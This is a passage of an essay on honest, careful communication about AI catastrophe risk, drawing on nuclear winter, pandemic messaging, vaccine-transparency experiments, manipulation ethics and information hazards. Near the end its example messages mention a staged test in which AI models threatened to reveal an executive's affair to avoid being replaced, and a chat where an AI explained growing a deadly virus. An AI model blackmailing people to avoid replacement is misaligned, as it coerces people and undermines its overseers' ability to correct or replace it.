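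Robock and colleagues also argue that the warning helped end the arms race. Reagan mentioned nuclear winter in a 1985 interview, and Mikhail Gorbachev later called the models "a great stimulus to us". These statements are good evidence that the warning reached both leaders but weaker evidence that it changed their decisions, because both had other reasons to cut their arsenals, and politicians often cite science that supports what they already want. Government interest in nuclear winter has stayed low since the Cold War, according to Johns Hopkins APL (2024).

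The argument for AI catastrophe also has several uncertain steps, and an early version may contain errors even if its conclusion is right. AI researchers are in a worse position than Sagan's group because they have no accepted model of how people might lose control of AI. Climate scientists could check parts of the group's model against volcanoes and forest fires, then run a better one. A policy is safer if it would still make sense even if the risk were half or a tenth of the estimate. AI experts should be wary of confident side predictions, such as how many jobs will disappear next year, because listeners may use them to judge the larger warning.

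### Four problems from pandemics

#### Advice that reverses

On February 29, 2020, the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told Americans to stop buying masks. He said masks would not protect the public from the coronavirus, but that health workers needed them. Five weeks later, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised everyone to wear a cloth face covering in public places where it was hard to keep their distance from others.

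Researchers had learned that people without symptoms could spread the virus, which was a good reason to change the advice. The problem was the first message, which presented a shortage partly as a fact about whether masks work. Many people wondered why nurses needed something ineffective. New evidence would not have contradicted Adams if he had said, "Masks are scarce and health workers need them most. We don't yet know how much they would help everyone else, and we'll tell you when we do."

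Advice about AI will probably change too, since systems improve quickly. An organization that now asks for safety tests may later ask for a halt. Fewer people will notice this than noticed the change in mask advice, which affected daily life, but opponents will keep the organization's old statements. If it is asking for tests only because Congress would reject a halt, it should say so from the start.

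#### Warnings that seem excessive

In early 1976, a new swine flu virus killed a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey. Health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. The pandemic never came, and in December the government suspended the program because some of the more than 40 million people vaccinated had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare form of paralysis.

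Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reviewed the 1976 decision to vaccinate Americans against swine flu for the government in 1978. They criticized officials for treating making the vaccine and using it as a single decision. The government could have made the vaccine, stored it, and started giving it out if the virus appeared elsewhere. Officials also hadn't said what evidence would make them reconsider, so as months passed without an outbreak, the program looked more foolish but no one had a clear reason to stop it.

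In 2009, Britain's chief medical officer published a planning range of 3,100 to 65,000 deaths from swine flu, and headlines featured the higher figure. An official review later counted 457 deaths. The World Health Organization had declared a pandemic because the virus was spreading widely, but many people thought the word meant that the virus was unusually deadly. The outbreak was still serious worldwide. A 2012 study estimated that it killed about 284,000 people, some 15 times the laboratory-confirmed number.

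Repeated false alarms can lead to deaths. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of warnings had been false. Those places may differ in other ways, but it is plausible that people stop taking shelter after several false warnings.

A warning can be reasonable even if the harm doesn't happen. If someone correctly gives a 10% chance of disaster, the disaster won't happen nine times out of ten. Flu returns often enough for people to compare some forecasts with what happened, but they can't judge warnings of an AI catastrophe that way. People who warn about AI should therefore avoid words such as "inevitable" unless they mean them.

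#### Success that looks like exaggeration

In spring 2020, Germany limited its first wave of COVID-19, and some Germans concluded that the restrictions had been unnecessary. The virologist Christian Drosten complained that people saw hospitals with empty beds and couldn't understand why their shops had to close.

Health officials warning about COVID-19 could point to other countries as evidence. By the end of 2020, Sweden, which had fewer restrictions that spring, had about ten times as many COVID-19 deaths per person as Norway. The two countries differed in other ways, but the gap made it harder to claim that the virus was harmless. People warning about AI may have no such comparison, because a system that escaped control in one country could harm every other country.

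Suppose safety rules cut the chance of an AI catastrophe over a decade from 10% to 5%. There would be no catastrophe in 95 out of 100 decades with the rules, and in 90 out of 100 without them. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the rules had worked. Campaigners can point to smaller results that people can check, such as a dangerous flaw that a required test found before a company used the system. They should avoid claiming that they prevented a catastrophe, since they can't know that.

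#### Fatigue

In March 2020, British officials worried that people would tire of restrictions if they began too early. More than 600 behavioral scientists signed a letter asking for the evidence behind this concern. A later study by Anna Petherick and colleagues, based on surveys of almost 240,000 people in 14 countries, found that people kept their distance somewhat less as 2020 went on, but wore masks more. This may be because people tire of demanding, isolating behavior sooner than of an easy habit.

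Most warnings about AI ask for attention or political support, not a daily sacrifice, so the rise and fall of interest in nuclear war is a closer parallel. Boyer links the decline after 1985 mainly to better relations with the Soviet Union, the arms agreements that followed, and Reagan's promise of a missile shield, so the volume of warnings doesn't seem to be the only cause. People may likewise lose interest in AI risk because the news seems reassuring, even if they aren't tired of hearing about it.

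### What openness costs and protects

Communicators may be tempted to leave out bad news about their own proposal for fear of losing support. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports preregistered experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes that tested whether disclosing bad news reduces support. Some participants read clear information about a vaccine, either favorable or unfavorable. Others read vague reassurance, for example that its side effects were "acceptable".

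In experiments, clear information about drawbacks made people less willing to accept the vaccine but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Michael Bang Petersen said that officials can discuss a stated drawback with people who hesitate because of it. He also said openness ensures long-term trust, which is plausible but goes beyond what these experiments tested.

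Other studies mostly had similar results. The Communication Initiative describes a British trial of 2,928 adults. Some read a message adapted from the National Health Service that simply called the vaccines safe and effective, while others read a balanced message that covered side effects and uncertainties. People trusted the balanced message no less than the other one, and those with neutral or negative views of the vaccine trusted it slightly more, according to the Harvard School of Public Health. In a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines, almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more skeptical of vaccines in general (*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*). The survey is weaker evidence because people who already distrusted vaccines may have blamed the communication afterward.

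Being open about uncertainty can also limit the loss of confidence when bad news follows. In *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns gave 2,165 British adults figures on the safety or effectiveness of an imaginary vaccine, either with or without a range. The range didn't make people less willing to take the vaccine. When participants then learned that the results were worse than the original estimate but still within the range, those who had seen the range lost less confidence.

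The protection presumably depends on choosing a wide enough range. Britain's 2009 flu forecast also gave a range, but the death toll was far below its lower end. All of these experiments also concerned vaccines, which people could accept or refuse for themselves. For AI, the equivalent of a side effect is a drawback of a proposed policy, such as slower medical research under a strict licensing law. Admitting that drawback may lose the campaign some supporters immediately, but fewer supporters should feel misled when an opponent brings it up.

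### Rules for a long campaign

A campaign should say in advance what would change its advice. The conditions must be things that outsiders can check, and some of them should lead the campaign to ask for less. If new evidence could only ever make its demands stricter, a skeptic could fairly conclude that nothing would satisfy it. During the pandemic, officials could adjust their advice as case numbers changed from week to week. For AI, the first unmistakable sign of lost control might be the catastrophe itself, so the conditions have to concern earlier signs, such as test results, smaller incidents and how quickly a company can shut its systems down. For example:

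> This is our position as of December 2026. Congress should require independent safety tests before companies deploy the most powerful AI systems. We review this advice every six months. We would accept lighter rules if outside researchers showed they could reliably catch a system hiding dangerous behavior. We would ask for a halt if a company tried to shut a system down and couldn't. We are not predicting a catastrophe in 2027.

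Predictions also need dates showing when they were made and when they can be judged. *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace* reports that after 1945 most experts thought the Soviet Union would need four or five years to build a bomb, while General Leslie Groves and Vannevar Bush, who had overseen the American project, said about twenty. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, close to what most experts had predicted. A date also makes a forecaster's errors easier to see, as the revisions to *AI 2027* showed, so it is wise to give a range of years and to date several smaller developments that should come before a catastrophe. If those arrive late, the campaign can revise its view before the main prediction fails.

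When a prediction or factual claim turns out to be wrong, the campaign should correct it where the original appeared, and say what was wrong, why, and whether the advice changes. A correction at the bottom of a web page won't reach people who heard the error on television. The campaign should correct errors that exaggerated the danger as readily as those that understated it, and do so before an opponent finds them. The vaccine experiments suggest that these corrections will reduce support somewhat in the short term.

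Finally, a campaign needs a plan for a year in which nothing happens. Such a year is often weak evidence, as a short calculation shows:

belief after a quiet year = (belief before × chance of a quiet year if the warning is right) ÷ overall chance of a quiet year

Campaigns that exaggerate a risk to get attention will lose more credibility when a year passes without a catastrophe. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a campaign is right about a yearly risk of 1%, and that otherwise the risk is zero. After one quiet year, the listener should still give the campaign a 49.7% chance of being right, and after ten quiet years, 47.5%. But if the campaign had announced a 50% chance of catastrophe within the year, one quiet year should cut the listener's belief to 33%.

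The calculation assumes a constant yearly risk, but most people who fear AI expect the risk to grow. They should say so early, because "the danger is still ahead" sounds like an excuse if people first hear it after a year without a catastrophe.

A campaign can also lose its own members in a quiet year. The atomic scientists gave speeches and were worn out within two years. Fiske found that people who stayed active against nuclear weapons thought about the issue often, believed that citizens could help prevent a war, and had support from family and friends. These are correlations, and activism may have produced some of the beliefs and friendships. Still, they are a reason to spend part of the budget on local groups that meet regularly, rather than all of it on the next round of publicity.

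New audiences will also need the risk explained from the beginning. Boyer taught a course on nuclear weapons in American culture in 1988 and 1989. One student had gone with her mother to the 1982 antinuclear rally in New York's Central Park, and she remembered the crowd of more than 500,000 as 50,000.

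## Checking a message for honesty and dangerous detail

A misleading message may persuade people as well as an honest one, so testing whether a message persuades doesn't show that it is honest. A true message can also do harm, for example by explaining how to make a weapon. Communicators should check for both problems before releasing a message.

### What counts as deception or manipulation

A lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false. Deception also includes creating a false belief with true statements or by dodging a question. Huppert and Levine, whose work Chicago Booth describes, define dishonesty as "communicating in a way that fosters false beliefs in others." Taken literally, this definition would count honest mistakes as dishonest. It seems fairer to count only false beliefs that the speaker intends, or foresees and does nothing to prevent.

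Manipulation is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes three main accounts, which treat it as hidden influence, as trickery, or as pressure that falls short of force. Each fits some ordinary examples poorly. A guilt trip is rarely hidden from its target, and nagging involves no trick.

The trickery account of manipulation is the most useful for public messages. In Claudia Mills's version, a manipulator offers "bad reasons, disguised as good" while knowing that they are bad. Robert Noggle's version also covers provoking emotions that don't fit the situation and drawing attention to something of little relevance. On this account, frightening people about a real danger isn't manipulative in itself, because fear is an appropriate response. The encyclopedia makes a similar point about graphic pictures of smoking's effects.

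Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. The encyclopedia gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone has a weaker excuse for manipulating voters. The interrogator knows that the bomb exists and has already tried honest persuasion, but a communicator may be wrong about AI, and honest warnings do persuade some people. Opponents who believe that slowing AI would lead to millions of deaths could use the same excuse, and the public would then have no reason to trust either side.

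### Five hard cases

A campaigner whose main fear is extinction might open a speech with job losses, which did better in message tests. *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* points out that even people who say only true things choose which ones to say. Having to choose doesn't excuse every choice. In the encyclopedia's comparison, a passenger on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into people, but still may not shove a rival for a job out of the door.

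The speech is honest if the campaigner thinks job losses matter and would give a straight answer to "What worries you most?" It is deceptive if the campaign recruits people to protect jobs while designing its policies for another purpose, because recruits would expect to know about that purpose. *On lies and liars* criticizes readers who deny that lies of omission are lies. Whether or not the omission counts as a lie, the campaign can test it by imagining its recruits reading its strategy document. If they would feel tricked, the campaign should tell them about the other purpose now.

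Whether it is honest to choose the most frightening true example is harder to judge. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* recommends vivid stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be", and acknowledges that such stories can make people think the harm is more common than it is. A communicator who knows this and says nothing about frequency lets a false belief form. The creator who replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in a video's title made the problem worse. Communicators can keep the example and fix the problem by adding how often the harm happens, or saying that nobody knows.

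Stating more confidence than one has is the clearest case of deception. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20% but says "AI will kill us all" has misreported their own belief, even if admitting doubt would persuade fewer people. Understating a fear to sound reasonable is as misleading as exaggerating it. Great confidence is honest if the speaker really has it. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares writes that if companies build superintelligence, "everyone dies". A critic can call that wrong, but Soares seems to believe it.

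A communicator may also be tempted to use an argument that tests well even though they think it is weak. In March 2026, the Social Change Lab measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about various AI harms. Environmental harms scored 100 on its index and human extinction scored 14, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology founder new to AI safety. But the AI researcher Andrew Ng argues in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026) that people greatly overestimate the environmental damage data centers do. A campaigner who agrees with Ng but uses the environmental argument anyway is manipulating people in Mills's sense, while one who has looked at the evidence and disagrees with him can use it honestly.

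Moral reframing makes honesty harder to judge. The political theorist Keith Dowding would rule out appeals to reasons the speaker doesn't accept, which seems to forbid an atheist from quoting scripture to a church. That is probably too strict. The atheist can say, "I don't share your faith, but if you believe people are stewards of creation, this should concern you." The congregation then knows that the speaker doesn't hold this reason and can judge whether it applies to them.

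Hiding who pays for a message is deceptive even if every sentence in it is true and the speaker believes it. Listeners use funding to decide how much to rely on a speaker, and hiding it leaves them thinking the speaker is independent. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission expects people paid to endorse a company's product to disclose that clearly. A video that only promotes a cause may fall outside those rules, but its viewers have the same reason to want to know who paid for it. The disclosure should be in the video, since few viewers will look for it on the sponsor's website.

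### The dispute over plain speaking

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider gave the best-known account of the tension between honesty and effectiveness in a 1989 magazine interview. He said that scientists must tell the whole truth, including their doubts, but that they also want a better world. Achieving that takes public support and therefore media coverage, so they "have to offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements" and say little about their doubts. Schneider called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. He said each scientist had to decide "what the right balance is between being effective and being honest", and he hoped that meant being both.

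Critics often leave out that last line. In 1996 the economist Julian Simon quoted Schneider as saying "Scientists should consider stretching the truth", which Schneider never said. The middle of the original, read alone, does sound like advice to play down doubts. Schneider replied that he had been criticizing the sound bite. He suggested that scientists use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and publish longer articles and books where people could look up the caveats. He also wanted them to tell audiences that the odds of a disaster are a scientific question, while what to do about it depends on values.

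Schneider followed this advice in a television debate shortly before his death. "I don't take 10% risks with planetary life support system," he said, and called that his personal view. Curry (2011), a climate scientist who often disagreed with Schneider, argues that only scientists who try to influence policy face the bind, and that metaphors win support more than they improve understanding. Almost everyone who warns about AI is trying to influence policy, so they can't avoid the bind by discussing only their own research.

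The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares leads, wants people who fear extinction to say so. MIRI (2024) aims to convince the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI, and argues that only the full message will motivate such a large step. It also says audiences "know when they're being manipulated". Soares adds that there may be no time to lead people gradually from familiar problems to superintelligence, and that the right response to deepfakes would do little to prevent it.

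Soares's main example is SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risk that the governor vetoed in 2024. MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* describes it as more or less a requirement to file annual safety reports. Soares thinks such a small demand looked "fishy" coming from people who expected everyone to die, and that politicians therefore took the bill for an attempt to protect big companies from competition. A friend of his who helped write the bill concluded instead that a slightly weaker version might have passed. Soares concedes that the evidence fits both explanations.

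Some better evidence suggests that people will listen to a blunt warning. More than 100 British parliamentarians backed ControlAI's statement on extinction after insiders had said nobody would. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals to endorse their book, and five praised it strongly, though most elected officials they approached declined to comment. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Jeffrey Ladish, who runs an AI safety nonprofit, tells strangers in bars "I think we might all die", and that they usually want to hear more. These are all campaigners' own accounts, and none shows that softer messages would have done worse.

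The claim that audiences detect evasion is weaker. In a 2006 analysis of many experiments, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people distinguished lies from truths only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. Opponents and journalists are more likely to expose a hidden purpose than listeners are to sense it. Ng already uses published message tests against the campaigners. He respects people who sincerely fear extinction, but objects to groups that survey the public to find messages that will turn people against AI.

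On the other side, John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, says his main concern is extinction but "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* also quotes Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First, who sees worries about jobs, children and surveillance as symptoms of the same problem, which is that a few companies answer to nobody. If he is right, a campaign that starts with jobs isn't changing the subject. Doctors and teachers also start from what people already care about, and people don't usually consider that deceptive.

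*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* makes the same case while saying openly that catastrophic risk matters. Its main precedent is the case of Molly Russell, a British girl whose death a coroner attributed partly to harmful online content. The Online Safety Act followed her father's campaigning and covers far more than the content that harmed her. But the Act still deals with online platforms, so it doesn't show that a law on chatbots would grow into one that could stop a company from building a system it can't control.

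The policy analyst Anton Leicht fears that a movement covering everyone's concerns would eventually drop extinction from its demands. This is the strongest objection to campaigning through other issues, because it applies even to a campaign that hides nothing. The two sides disagree less about honesty than they seem to. Sherman tells reporters what he fears most, and Soares agrees that campaigners can emphasize where the issues overlap. A speaker can start with jobs and still name extinction in the same talk. Neither side has much evidence on whether this approach leads to a law that reduces the risk of catastrophe.

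### Information that can do harm

In 2011, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. The dangerous information can be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, or just a general idea without instructions, such as that a certain kind of weapon is possible. Bostrom also described attention hazards, in which the facts are already public but pointing to them helps someone choose among many possible ways to do harm.

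Al-Qaeda's interest in chemical and biological weapons is a real example of an attention hazard. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of these weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. A warning about AI misuse can say that AI might help someone cause an epidemic without naming the pathogen, the hardest step, or the wording that got a chatbot to help.

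Warnings can also attract people to AI. According to Transformer, Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* partly motivated the founding of OpenAI, and fear of starting a race was one reason AI safety researchers avoided publicity for years. That fear is a much weaker reason now that AI is widely known to be powerful, but it still applies to a message that points to a particular research method or might persuade another government to join the race.

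Ng says some companies spread alarm to promote the power of their technology. Noahpinion's *AI has the worst sales pitch* asks why anyone would build something they thought had a 25% chance of wiping out humanity, which makes the warnings sound like terrible advertising. Both may be right about different audiences, since a claim that repels customers might still impress an investor or a general. Communicators can reduce the risk of promoting the technology by describing what went wrong. For example, "The company took a week to notice" makes a product sound less impressive than "It outsmarted the world's best engineers."

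A message can also put people in danger. In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a man who had reportedly written about extinction risk from AI. One attack can't show that warnings cause violence, and Transformer argues that political organizing gives angry people a better outlet. But a message should never include home addresses or language that sounds like a call to attack. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him talking about burning down AI labs. He said he regretted the wording.

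#### The cost of secrecy

Secrecy also has a drawback, because it keeps the public from checking claims. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Some researchers accused it of seeking publicity, and outsiders couldn't test the full model to settle the question. OpenAI released the full version that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Withholding information can also reveal that a secret exists. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin.

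An organization can often reveal more about its work than it thinks. A reader commenting on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* objected that MIRI was asking the public for money while withholding most of its work as too dangerous to share. The reader suggested listing the safe projects and, for the others, giving the hours spent, the kind of project and whether each was still running.

Nobody should decide alone to publish a dangerous detail. If ten people know it, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish, the chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Bostrom and two colleagues called this the "unilateralist's curse". Asking the others first and giving weight to their objections makes the mistake much less likely.

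Staged disclosure is a compromise between secrecy and openness. An organization that discovers a danger starts by telling the people who can fix it and agreeing with them on a date for going public. Security researchers often allow 90 days for a software flaw. Meanwhile, independent experts check the claim. The public then learns what the danger is, who confirmed it and what kind of detail the organization is withholding. The details follow once a fix is in place. If no fix is possible, as with a method for making a pathogen, the details may have to stay secret permanently. The public then depends entirely on the experts who checked the claim, so those experts shouldn't rely on the organization for money.

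### A check before release

Suppose an advocacy group pays an online creator to read out this message, written for this example:

> Data centers are drinking our rivers dry. AI models blackmail people 96% of the time, and scientists agree that AI will soon wipe us out. Watch the full chat in which an AI model explains how to grow a deadly virus, then tell Congress to ban new data centers.

The group's main fear is extinction, which it considers about 10% likely this century. It thinks water use is a minor problem.

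| Question to ask | Problem in the sample | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Do we believe every reason we give? | The group doesn't think water use matters much | Cut it |
| Can listeners tell what worries us most? | The campaign seems to be about rivers | Say that it is about extinction |
| Does the example give a false idea of how common the behavior is? | The 96% is the highest rate from a staged test | Describe the test |
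| Do we sound as sure as we are? | "Will soon" and "scientists agree" are both false | Give the 10% and mention the disagreement |
| Do listeners know who paid? | The creator doesn't tell them | Name the group first |
| Could a detail help or encourage someone to do harm? | The chat might contain usable instructions | Remove it and alert the developer |

Someone outside the group should answer the questions too, preferably a critic, because writers easily overlook what their own words imply. A corrected version might read:

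> [Name of group] paid me to make this video. It works to prevent human extinction from AI, and it estimates the chance of that at about 10% this century. That's its own judgment, and experts disagree. In a staged test, AI models threatened to reveal a company executive's affair to avoid being replaced. The researchers had left them few other options, but nobody had told them to make threats. Please ask your representative to support independent safety tests for the most powerful AI before companies use it.

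The request changed because the group had chosen the ban on data centers to match the argument about rivers. A group that wants the ban in order to slow AI development could keep it and give that reason.
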